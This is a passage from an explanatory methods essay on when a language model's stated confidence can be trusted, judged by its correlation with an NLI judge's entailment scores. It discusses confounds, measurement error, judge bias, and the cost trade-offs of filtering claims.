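A model is usually more accurate about famous subjects, and reference works usually cover them in more detail. So V and E both tend to be higher for claims about famous subjects, even if, among those claims, V is unrelated to whether a document supports them. This invented example has four easy claims and four hard ones. Within each group, every value of V occurs once with every value of E.

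| | Lower V | Higher V |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | V 0.80, with E 0.5 and 0.9 | V 0.90, with E 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Hard claims | V 0.55, with E 0.0 and 0.4 | V 0.65, with E 0.0 and 0.4 |

Within each group, V does not help to predict E, so the correlation is zero. But the easy claims have a mean V of 0.85 and a mean E of 0.7, while the hard ones have means of 0.60 and 0.2. Over all eight claims, the covariance is 0.03125 and the standard deviations are 0.1346 and 0.3202, so the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.725.

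The pooled correlation is somewhat useful for sorting claims about many subjects, because unsupported claims are more common where V is low. But knowing only whether each claim is easy or hard would predict E slightly better, with a correlation of 0.78. V would not help someone check a single article about a single subject.

One remedy is the within-group correlation. The analyst subtracts the group's mean V and mean E from each claim's scores and correlates what is left, which gives zero here. Another is the partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that a third variable D can explain:

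partial r = [r(V,E) − r(V,D) × r(E,D)] / √{[1 − r(V,D)²] × [1 − r(E,D)²]}

If D is 1 for easy claims and 0 for hard ones, its correlation is 0.928 with V and 0.781 with E. The product of these two correlations is 0.725, which equals the correlation between V and E, so the partial correlation controlling for D is also zero.

Both remedies need a good measure of difficulty. In a larger version of this example, suppose the researchers put one claim in ten in the wrong group, and their mistakes are unrelated to V or E. The partial correlation is then 0.50 instead of zero. If they misplace one claim in four, it is 0.67, hardly lower than the pooled value.

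*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures a question's difficulty by the share of a large set of models that get it wrong, and finds that this partly matches human judgements. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller version of this measure to test V against correctness. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, attempted tasks from nine benchmarks. For each model, the researchers sorted the tasks by how many of the other three models had solved them, and compared right and wrong attempts only within the same level of difficulty.

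Holding difficulty constant lowered the average AUROC of V only from 0.765 to 0.736. On the mathematics and physics problems in OlympiadBench, AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.746, but on MMLU-Pro it hardly changed. Difficulty therefore seems to explain a small part of V's relation to correctness in these models. Four levels are a coarse measure of difficulty, though, and difficulty could have a larger effect on a correlation between V and E, because how much information documents contain about a subject also depends on how well known it is.

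Averaging scores over each subject can also increase the correlation. In *LoVeC*, GPT-4o rated each sentence against search results. For one trained version of Llama-3-8B, the Spearman correlation between V and the rating was 0.60 over single sentences and 0.73 over whole answers. Averaging removes some noise, but it also makes the correlation reflect mostly differences between subjects.

An association in pooled data can disappear within groups. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) linked certain mismatches between stated confidence and confidence inferred from behaviour to questions with digits or several named entities in the pooled data. Within single groups, no such feature had a significant association. Weak effects can go undetected in small groups, but the features may also have only marked which group a question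 came from.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on machine translation, includes a deliberately limited metric that scores a translation from the source sentence alone. The metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot identify the better one. It could still correlate with human ratings across sentences, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. A study of V and E could include a similar check by giving each claim a score that depends only on its subject, such as the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. If this score correlates with E as strongly as V does, V may reflect little more than how well known the subject is.

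Saturation can distort an average of within-group correlations. If a model gives every claim about a subject the same V, the correlation for that subject is undefined, and software usually leaves it out of the average. *Ties Matter* (2023) finds that leaving out such groups can raise the average correlation of translation metrics. Suppose a study covers ten subjects, each with the same number of claims and the same spread of E. V varies in only two of them, by the same amount, and its correlation with E is 0.8 in both. The average of the defined correlations is then 0.8. Subtracting each subject's means from its V and E values and then pooling all ten subjects gives a correlation of 0.36, because E varies in the other eight subjects but V does not.

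Pooling claims about different subjects can also hide a correlation. Suppose two claims about a famous subject have (V, E) values of (0.80, 0.1) and (0.90, 0.5), and two about an obscure subject have (0.55, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.9). The correlation is 1 within each pair but −0.39 over all four claims. This pattern could occur if the model adds details about famous people that their short biographies leave out.

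*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes three ways to compute correlations in studies of several models: by item, by system, or without grouping. For V and E, it usually makes sense to compute a separate correlation for each model, since the aim is to find that model's unsupported claims.

### Length, specificity and copied phrases

Longer claims usually contain more details that can be wrong. If a document has a 90% chance of supporting each detail, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of supporting all the details in a five-detail claim. A well-calibrated model therefore gives the longer claim a lower stated confidence (V), and a good judge gives it a lower entailment probability (E), so this part of the correlation is genuine. It is misleading only if the model lowers V for any long sentence, however well the document supports it.

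A set that mixes vague and precise claims can also show a correlation between V and E, even if V is useless for comparing two precise dates. For example, "The Harwick Bridge opened in the 1930s" should usually get a higher V and a higher E than "The Harwick Bridge opened on 4 May 1934".

Holding length constant in a partial correlation could remove real agreement as well as the confound. It would also remove some of the effect of difficulty, since *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* finds that harder problems tend to have longer solutions. A better control is to compare claims of the same form, such as the opening years of different bridges.

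Copied phrases matter mostly when the prompt includes the passage. If the model repeats words from the passage, the familiar wording may raise V, and the overlap can raise E because NLI models can use shared words as a shortcut for judging entailment. Researchers can test this by rewording a sample of claims, checking that the meaning is the same, and collecting both scores again. If the correlation drops, wording probably produced part of it.

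### Hedges

Hedges such as "probably" can create or hide a correlation. They create one if the judge mistakenly gives hedged claims a low E, because V is usually low for these claims too. A judge that ignores hedges can hide one. For example, if the passage gives 1934 as the bridge's opening year, the judge may wrongly assign a high E to "It is unlikely that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1934", while a model that knows the date should give that claim a low V.

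*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested whether NLI models correctly handle such words, which include "likely" and "almost certainly". Sileo and Moens took the words' usual numerical meanings from a survey of 123 people and combined them with human probability ratings that Chen and colleagues had collected for premise-hypothesis pairs.

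Each pair had two versions of the hypothesis, one with a fitting hedge and one with a hedge at least 40 percentage points away from the human rating. For the premise that a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, the fitting version was "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and the mismatched version was "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture." A model passed if it gave the fitting version the higher entailment score.

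RoBERTa, trained on an ordinary NLI dataset, passed 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People chose the fitting version 89.5% of the time. Further training on examples of this kind raised RoBERTa to 84.4%, so the weakness came largely from its training data. The model had only 123 million parameters, and newer judges may do better, but its result shows that an NLI model can perform well on ordinary sentences and still be nearly insensitive to hedges.

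Some hedges are part of the claim, so researchers have to keep them. To test how the judge responds to these hedges, they can score a sample of the claims with the original hedge, without it, and with an opposite one.

### Judges with the same blind spots

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model that answered, especially if the judge is also a large language model. Suppose both models learned from the same web pages the false claim that an actor appears in a film. The answering model states 95% confidence in the claim, and the judge may call it supported even if the passage never mentions the actor. V and E would then both be high because the two models share the same error.

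*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, a shared company or architecture added about 7 to 8 points.

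They also used some models' answers to grade other models. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

Choosing a judge from a different company therefore may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the usual design-effect formula, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

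Item difficulty explains little of the correlation between leading models' errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between pairs of these models stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The average between a leading model and a small open-weight one was just 0.07 on the first dataset. In this respect, a small judge may be a better check on a leading model, though it will probably make more mistakes.

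Even a different kind of judge may share a language model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between large language models and two specialised judge models from different vendors. Some of the apparent errors may come from unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters, which would affect any judge. None of these studies measured errors on entailment, so the correlations may be larger or smaller for NLI judges.

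Researchers can check for shared errors on claims that people have labelled as unsupported, where the judge's mistakes should not depend on V. Suppose V is high for half of 100 such claims. If the judge wrongly accepts 15 of the high-confidence claims and 3 of the others, V and the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.31, although the documents support none of the claims. Difficulty and wording could produce the same pattern, so it helps to repeat the check with a second judge and with claims of similar form.

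### Training against a judge

The link between V and a judge is strongest when someone has trained the model to match that judge's scores. *LoVeC* describes two ways to do this. In one, a fact-checking model rates each sentence that the model writes, and the model gets a reward that depends on both the rating and its stated confidence. Apart from scaling and some smaller terms, the reward for a sentence is:

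f × log(V) + (1 − f) × log(1 − V)

Here f is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given f, the reward is highest when V equals f. If ratings vary among sentences that the model cannot tell apart, the best V is the average of those ratings.

The reward therefore trains the model to predict the fact-checker's ratings, including its mistakes. Suppose the fact-checker gives sentences about awards an average rating of 0.9, but sources support only half of them. A model that states 0.9 receives an average of −0.33 from this formula, and a model that correctly states 0.5 receives −0.69. Training pushes V towards 0.9, and a later comparison with the same fact-checker would show good agreement.

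The other method in *LoVeC* trains the model on pairs of responses with the same sentences but different confidence scores. The model learns to prefer scores that match GPT-4o's ratings over random ones. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for the final test, although the test covered new subjects. GPT-4o based its ratings on search results, so the test comes fairly close to comparing V with an outside judge that uses documents. But GPT-4o rated factual correctness from 0 to 10, not the probability of entailment.

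When the researchers asked Llama-3-8B for its confidence in each sentence, V had a Spearman correlation of 0.13 with GPT-4o's ratings. After they trained the model on GPT-4o's ratings, the correlation rose to 0.60. To find out whether GPT-4o was necessary, they repeated the training with ratings that Llama-3-8B had produced itself from the same evidence. V's correlation with GPT-4o's ratings was still 0.58.

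Imitation of GPT-4o's particular habits therefore seems to explain little of the improvement in ranking. The levels of V depended more on the choice of judge, since calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.10 with the self-made ratings. GPT-4o's ratings also correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating on 312 sentences, so the improvement probably reflects facts as well as agreement between models. But both judges used the same evidence and may share errors, which only human labels can reveal.

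Using a model's own consensus as the training signal carries a clearer risk. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave models a record of their results on similar tasks to help them revise their confidence. When the grades in that record came from the majority of a model's repeated answers, the model's confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with real grades on questions where the majority was wrong. Grades from a language-model judge that never saw the answer key worked almost as well as real grades, even though the judge was wrong about 9% of the time. An imperfect judge can therefore be good enough if it does not repeat the model's mistakes.

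A study of V and E needs a held-out judge, one that was not used to train the model, choose its final version or adjust its prompts. Its training data and architecture should preferably differ from those of the training judge. If V agrees much more with the training judge than with a held-out judge of similar quality, training probably caused the difference.

### Missing evidence

Other problems make agreement look weaker than it is. When a search program fails to find the right passage, E is low even though the document supports the claim. Suppose a model states 0.9 for 50 supported claims and 0.6 for 50 unsupported ones, and the judge gives the first group an E of 1 and the second an E of 0. The correlation is 1, but it falls to 0.73 if the search misses the evidence for 15 of the supported claims and the judge gives those an E of 0.

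Failed searches for passages can create a correlation if they are more common for obscure subjects, where the model's stated confidence is also lower. Researchers can check for this by having people find the right passages for a sample of claims, then comparing the results with those from the original searches.

A better search cannot help when the source omits a true claim, like the one about DiCaprio and *Inception*. People can mark whether the document addresses each claim, so that researchers can report results separately for claims it addresses and claims it doesn't. The judge's "neutral" label is a poor substitute, because filtering by it would remove claims based on their E, including any supported claims that the judge had misread.

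Some claims are entailed only by several passages together. One passage might state that Elena Moor designed the Harwick Bridge and another that the Harwick Bridge crosses the River Elling. The two together entail that Moor designed a bridge over the River Elling, but neither does alone. A judge that scores passages one at a time gives this claim a low E, even if the researcher takes the highest score. The researcher can also score the passages joined together, after testing whether the longer premise causes more false matches.

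When a claim needs more than one passage to support it, the judge can wrongly give it a low entailment probability (E). The direction of the bias again depends on the model's stated confidence (V). If V is high for these claims, their low E hides agreement. If V is low because the claims are hard for the model, the judge's error creates agreement. It is therefore worth labelling these claims and showing how the correlation changes without them.

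### Keeping only some of the claims

A study may include only confident answers, perhaps because a product hides the rest. This reduces the range of V and usually lowers the correlation. If the relationship is a straight line and E has the same scatter at every V, the new correlation is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the original correlation and u is the standard deviation of V after filtering divided by the standard deviation before filtering. If filtering reduces the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.08, u is 0.4, and a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.23. The average E at each remaining value of V does not change, so a plot of E against V still shows how they are related over that range. The best control is to keep the unfiltered answers.

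Filtering by both scores can reverse a correlation. Suppose V and E are unrelated and each is high for half of the claims. If a company deletes every claim for which both are low, the correlation among the rest is −0.5. Logs from a system that already removes doubtful claims are therefore poor data for this comparison.

Missing confidence values can have a similar effect, and an overall average can hide how many there are. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, averaging over prompt wordings would give 60 to 70% readable values for Mistral-7B and hide the one wording that mostly failed. They therefore reported each combination of model, dataset and prompt separately, and averaged calibration results only over combinations with at least 80% readable values.

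That threshold guards against severe losses but does not remove bias. Suppose V and E are unrelated over 100 claims, with 25 claims in each combination of high and low scores. If the confidence is unreadable for 15 of the claims with low V and high E, 85% of the values are still readable, but the correlation across the remaining claims is 0.21.

Researchers can calculate E even when V is missing, so they can compare E between claims with and without a readable V. They can also ask the model again for the missing values in a stricter format and report both sets of results.

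Parsing errors are harder to notice because they produce wrong values instead of missing ones. When Karmakar and Chatterjee let models write out their reasoning but scored only the first character of each response, average accuracy on science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same responses for the final answer gave 76%. A program that takes the first number in a response as V could make a similar mistake, such as recording a date. Someone should read a sample of the original responses to check.

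### Effects and controls

| Confound | Usual effect on the correlation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and topic | Creates it, but can hide or reverse it | Correlate within subjects, and use a difficulty measure from other models |
| Subjects for which V never varies | Raises the average within-group correlation if left out | Subtract each subject's means and pool all subjects |
| Length and specificity | Creates it, partly for good reason | Compare claims of the same form |
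| Copied phrases | Creates it | Reword a sample and collect both scores again |
| Hedges | Creates it if the judge penalises them, hides it if the judge ignores them | Remove hedges about the model's certainty, and test the judge on the rest |
| Errors shared by model and judge | Creates it | Use judges with different training, and test V against E on claims that people call unsupported |
| Training against the judge | Creates it | Use a held-out judge and human labels |
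| Wrong or missing passages | Hides it, unless searches fail more often where V is low | Have people find the passages for a sample |
| True claims absent from the source | Hides it | Have people mark what the document addresses, and report both groups |
| Claims that need several passages | Hides it if V is high, creates it if V is low | Label these claims, and also score the joined passages |
| Keeping only confident answers | Hides it | Keep all answers, or report how far the range of V has shrunk |
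| Removing claims with a low V and a low E | Hides or reverses it | Collect claims before any filter |
| Missing or unreadable confidence | Either | Compare E for readable and unreadable cases, and ask again |

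## How high a correlation would justify trust?

Suppose stated confidence (V) still correlates with entailment probability (E) after researchers control for all these confounds. Whether that correlation justifies trusting V depends on how people will use V. In this invented example, two models each make 1,000 claims. The judge makes no mistakes, so E is 1 for every supported claim and 0 for the rest. Each model uses only two confidence values, and an engineer keeps the claims with the higher value.

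| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher V, supported | 475 | 948 |
| Higher V, unsupported | 25 | 2 |
| Lower V, supported | 0 | 42 |
| Lower V, unsupported | 500 | 8 |
| Correlation between V and E | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Unsupported share of the kept claims | 5.0% | 0.2% |

If the engineer can accept at most 0.5% unsupported claims, only model B is good enough, despite its much lower correlation. Model A's confidence separates supported from unsupported claims far better, but more than half of the model's claims are unsupported, so even a low error rate leaves too many of them among the claims the engineer keeps. With model B, 99% of the claims are supported before the engineer removes any. A correlation does not account for this starting rate, the threshold or how harmful each kind of error is, so no single minimum correlation can suit every use.

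### Weak, moderate and strong

Researchers often call correlations weak, moderate or strong, but they disagree about the cutoffs, so "strong" may start at 0.5 or at 0.7. The table shows what several correlations would mean for V and E if the two scores had a joint bell-shaped distribution. Real scores rarely have one, so the figures are only a guide.

| Correlation | Share of the variance in E that V accounts for | Chance that V and E put two random claims in the same order |
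|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.5, V and E disagree a third of the time about which of two claims has more support. A correlation of that size may be strong evidence that the two scores are related, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two sentences to delete.

Customary thresholds for reliability have a similar problem. *A standard for test reliability in group research* argues that the effect of reliability on correlations does not justify the convention that a test's reliability should be at least 0.70 or 0.80. Researchers who only want to detect a relationship can make up for a less reliable test by studying more people. Someone deciding about a single claim cannot do this, because collecting V for another 10,000 claims does not make V more informative about that one.

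### How measurement error lowers a correlation

Random error in either score weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. It depends on each score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that does not come from random error:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of V × reliability of E)

Suppose the model's stated confidence has a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's entailment probability has a reliability of 0.8. Even if the underlying correlation is 1, the observed correlation is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. An underlying correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.51.

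A correlation can therefore look modest mainly because the measurements are noisy. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a review of research on attractiveness ratings, reports an average correlation of 0.70 between ratings based on still and moving images. If each kind of rating has a reliability of 0.73, the highest possible correlation is 0.73, and the corrected correlation is 0.70 / 0.73, or 0.96. Using another published reliability, 0.84, gives a corrected correlation of 0.83, so the correction depends heavily on which reliability one chooses.

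Researchers can estimate the reliability of V by measuring it twice for each claim and correlating the two sets of values. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast cells, estimates reliability from repeated measurements in this way. This does not work for a typical NLI classifier, which returns the same number every time and would seem perfectly reliable. Rewording the claim without changing its meaning and scoring it again would be more informative, but would still miss some systematic errors. For example, a judge that accepts any claim about the right topic may be very consistent and still often wrong.

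The formula also assumes that the errors in V and E are uncorrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* derives the effect of an error common to both measurements, which can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. Suppose V and E have no underlying relationship, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.16. Correcting for attenuation raises it to 0.25, further from the true value of zero.

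### Why correction does not improve an individual report

The corrected correlation estimates how well V and E would agree without random error, but a user sees V with its error included. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.63 and E has a standard deviation of 0.30. A straight-line prediction of E from V then has a typical error of 0.30 × √(1 − 0.63²), or about 0.23. Even if the correction raises the correlation to 1, the values of V don't change, so the typical error is still about 0.23.

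In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats several warnings from an earlier article on the correction for measurement error. The correction's proper use is to help researchers tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the scores are really unrelated. It does not improve the measures or their predictive power, and it does not replace precise measurement.

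Correcting a correlation for unreliable measurement can give unstable results when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, examined psychological tests of how well people suppress an automatic response. In one realistic simulation, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. In another, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. About 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

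Rouder and colleagues also explain that testing more people makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low, whereas giving each person more trials reduces the bias. For V, this means asking for confidence in each claim several times and averaging the answers. If the errors are independent, averaging four values raises the reliability of V from 0.5 to 0.8. Perfect underlying agreement would then appear as a correlation of 0.80 instead of 0.63, and the typical error in predicting E would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. Unlike the statistical correction, averaging makes the number for each claim more informative, but the result applies only to a product that also asks four times.

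### From agreement with the judge to truth

People usually want to know whether V tracks correctness (T), and it is tempting to get there in two steps: V agrees with E, and E agrees with T. But as with sample consistency earlier, the two correlations set only wide limits on the third. The limits come from rearranging the formula for partial correlation:

r(V,T) = r(V,E) × r(E,T) + p × √{[1 − r(V,E)²] × [1 − r(E,T)²]}

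Here p is the partial correlation between V and T with E held constant, which lies between −1 and 1. If r(V,E) is 0.6 and r(E,T) is 0.7, then r(V,T) is within 0.57 of 0.42, so it can lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99.

Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass (2011) explain this geometrically in *Correlation Angles and Inner Products*. A correlation is the cosine of an angle between two variables, and these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between V and T cannot exceed the sum of the other two. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to angles of about 53° and 46°. The angle between V and T can therefore be as large as 99°, which means their correlation could be slightly negative.

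A positive correlation between V and T is guaranteed only if the two angles add up to less than 90°. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows that this happens when the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1. In the example, the sum is 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, which is too low. If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation, and each must be at least 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5.

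In this small example, the link fails because the judge's score depends partly on truth and partly on familiar wording, while V depends only on the wording.

| Claim | V | E | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Familiar wording | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Unfamiliar wording | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar wording | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |

V and E have a correlation of 0.71, and so do E and T, but the correlation between V and T is zero.

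The product of the two known correlations, 0.42 in the earlier example, is not a safe estimate here either. According to a comment on *when is correlation transitive*, the product is useful only when nothing else is known about how the three variables are related.

The estimate can fail even when V contains no information about truth beyond what E contains. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) shows that two positive correlations need not lead to a third in this situation if the relationships are not straight lines. Suppose equal numbers of claims have an E of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The model states confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 for these groups, and 60%, 40% and 70% of the claims in them are true. V and truth both correlate positively with E (0.33 and 0.08), but their correlation with each other is −0.20 because the model is most confident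 about the middle group, where the fewest claims are true.

### What a weak judge would require

The same limits apply when support (S) replaces T. In Williams's tests on clinical summaries, an NLI judge's validity was about 0.3. With a judge that weak, the correlation between V and E would have to exceed √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, to guarantee a positive correlation between V and S. If V and E had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between V and S could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. If a model's stated confidence is so saturated that about half of its claims get the same value, ties cap the rank correlation between V and E below the required 0.95.

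Judges' scores can be similarly weak predictors of correctness. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (Fortier-Dubois and Rosati, 2022) used NLI models to score answers, with each question's accompanying passage as the premise. The entailment score had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.37 on multiple-choice questions and 0.31 on questions whose answer is a phrase from the passage. To guarantee that V tracks correctness, its correlation with such a judge's scores would have to exceed 0.93 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.95 for the others.

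Even a judge that identifies support perfectly can be a poor predictor of truth. In the earlier example, a document supports 60 of 100 claims, but most of the other 40 are also true. The correlation between support and truth is only 0.17, so the correlation between V and E would have to exceed 0.98 to guarantee a positive correlation between V and T. If only 4 of the 40 unsupported claims are true, the correlation between support and truth is 0.85, and the correlation between V and E only has to exceed 0.52.

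All three correlations must come from the same items and be of the same kind, such as all Spearman. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) considers what the limits imply when researchers connect variables from different studies. A correlation between V and E on biographies cannot be combined with a judge's validity on scientific claims, because either number might be quite different on the other material. But researchers who have truth labels for the same claims can correlate V with T directly and do not need the limits. The calculation is therefore most useful as a warning against combining separate results to argue for V.

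### What happens when someone acts on V

Suppose an answering system produces 1,000 claims, and a document fails to support 100 of them. An engineer keeps the 800 with the highest V.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Removed | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to 7.5%, at the cost of 160 good claims. The correlation between being kept and being supported is:

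(740 × 40 − 60 × 160) / √(800 × 200 × 900 × 100) = 0.17

This correlation is weak by the usual labels, but removing 200 claims at random would eliminate only about 20 unsupported ones, and V eliminates twice as many. The usual labels also don't account for the threshold, which limits the correlation to 0.67. Even if the 200 removed claims included all 100 unsupported ones, the other 100 would be good claims.

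Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Losing a good claim counts as 1 unit of harm, and an unsupported claim that reaches the reader counts as several. The table compares using the filter with keeping every claim and with publishing none.

| Cost of an unsupported claim | Keep all 1,000 | Keep the top 800 | Publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 280 | 900 |
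| 8 | 800 | 640 | 900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,360 | 900 |

The filter is the best of the three options only when publishing an unsupported claim is between 4 and about 12 times as bad as losing a good one. At a ratio of 2, which might apply to a list of ideas that someone will check anyway, the filter does more harm than good. At 20, which might apply to medical advice, it removes too few errors, and publishing nothing is better.

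The answer may be different if a person checks the 200 low-confidence claims instead of deleting them. No supported claims are lost, and one in five of the checked claims turns out to be unsupported, compared with one in ten in a random sample. That could be worthwhile if each check takes little effort, though the 60 unsupported claims with high confidence would still reach readers.

### When agreement makes a signal redundant

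An engineer who wants to use V in place of an NLI judge needs the two to agree closely. One who wants to combine them needs some disagreement, because a second score helps only if it contains something the first does not. If V and E have correlations of a and b with support, and c with each other, the best weighted sum of the two has this correlation with support:

combined correlation = √[(a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)]

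Suppose the model's stated confidence and the judge's entailment probability each have a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. If the two scores are uncorrelated with each other, their best linear combination has a correlation of 0.71 with correctness. That falls to 0.58 if the correlation between the scores is 0.5, and to 0.51 if it is 0.9, which is hardly better than either score alone. But a low correlation between the scores does not by itself mean that they are worth combining, since random noise would also have a low correlation with the judge's score.

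Work on earlier question-answering systems shows how much a second signal can add. In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) studied a system that answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to the phrase, not a confidence it stated. They turned each question and answer into a statement, rewrote the passage sentence containing the answer so that it made sense alone, and used an NLI model to test whether that sentence entailed the statement. They then combined the system's confidence with the entailment probability, using only 100 questions to set the two weights.

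When the system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 81.6 to 87.1 on average over five datasets. NLI models trained only on ordinary NLI data did poorly by themselves. One also trained on examples made from questions and answers did about as well as the system's own confidence. Combining the two signals improved the results, so they must have made partly different mistakes.

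Some of the disagreement arose because an answer can be correct without being supported by the passage. Asked who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, the system correctly answered Ted Danson, but the passage did not mention that his character is the bad guy, so the NLI model rejected the answer. Chen, Choi and Durrett examined 100 of the NLI model's apparent errors on each of three datasets. On one dataset, 23 of the errors were correct answers that the passage did not adequately support, and on another, 42 were. They conclude that whether to reject such answers depends on the application.

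Adding NLI scores may help much less when the model's confidence is already a good guide to correctness. In Fortier-Dubois and Rosati's multiple-choice tests, the answering model's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with correctness, and adding the entailment and contradiction scores raised average accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.6%. For answers that were phrases from a passage, confidence had a correlation of just 0.19 with correctness, and adding the entailment score raised average F1 on the most confident 20% of answers from 72.8 to 75.0. The measures differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

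Adding a second signal can also reduce accuracy. On the most confident 20% of multiple-choice answers, adding the entailment score lowered average accuracy from 97.5% to 95.4%. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati had set the weights on 100 examples from a single dataset, and those weights may not have suited the other datasets.

### Criteria for trusting V

Human labels on a sample of claims are the most important requirement, because V and E can agree for reasons unrelated to the document. The sample should include both kept and removed claims, and it often needs to be larger than expected. Suppose people label 200 of the 800 kept claims in the example and find 15 unsupported. The estimated error rate is 7.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 12%, which includes the original rate of 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, people would have to label 300 kept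 claims and find no unsupported ones. These figures assume that the claims are independent, and several claims from one answer provide less information than the same number of independent claims.

V should also leave fewer unsupported claims than simple filters that remove the same number of claims. In the example, it leaves 60, compared with about 80 for random removal. If removing the 200 longest claims also leaves 60, V is no better a filter than claim length. Researchers should also test the NLI judge as a filter. If removing the 200 claims with the lowest E leaves only 30 unsupported claims, V is mainly useful where no document is available or the judge is too slow.

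The advantage should hold among claims about the same subject and among claims of the same form. Otherwise, a rule that removes all claims about obscure people might work just as well.

The result should also hold with a second judge trained differently. Goo and colleagues' three judges often disagreed about which citations to flag, so a result from one of them could easily be specific to that judge. If V tracks E from one judge but not from another of similar validity, researchers should use human labels to find out why before anyone relies on V.

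Finally, the error rate among the kept claims has to be acceptable for the intended use. People should set the maximum error rate before they see the results, choose the threshold for V on one set of labelled claims, and test it on another set from the same kind of material. The threshold also has to keep enough claims to be useful, and a saturated model may have no threshold that meets both requirements.
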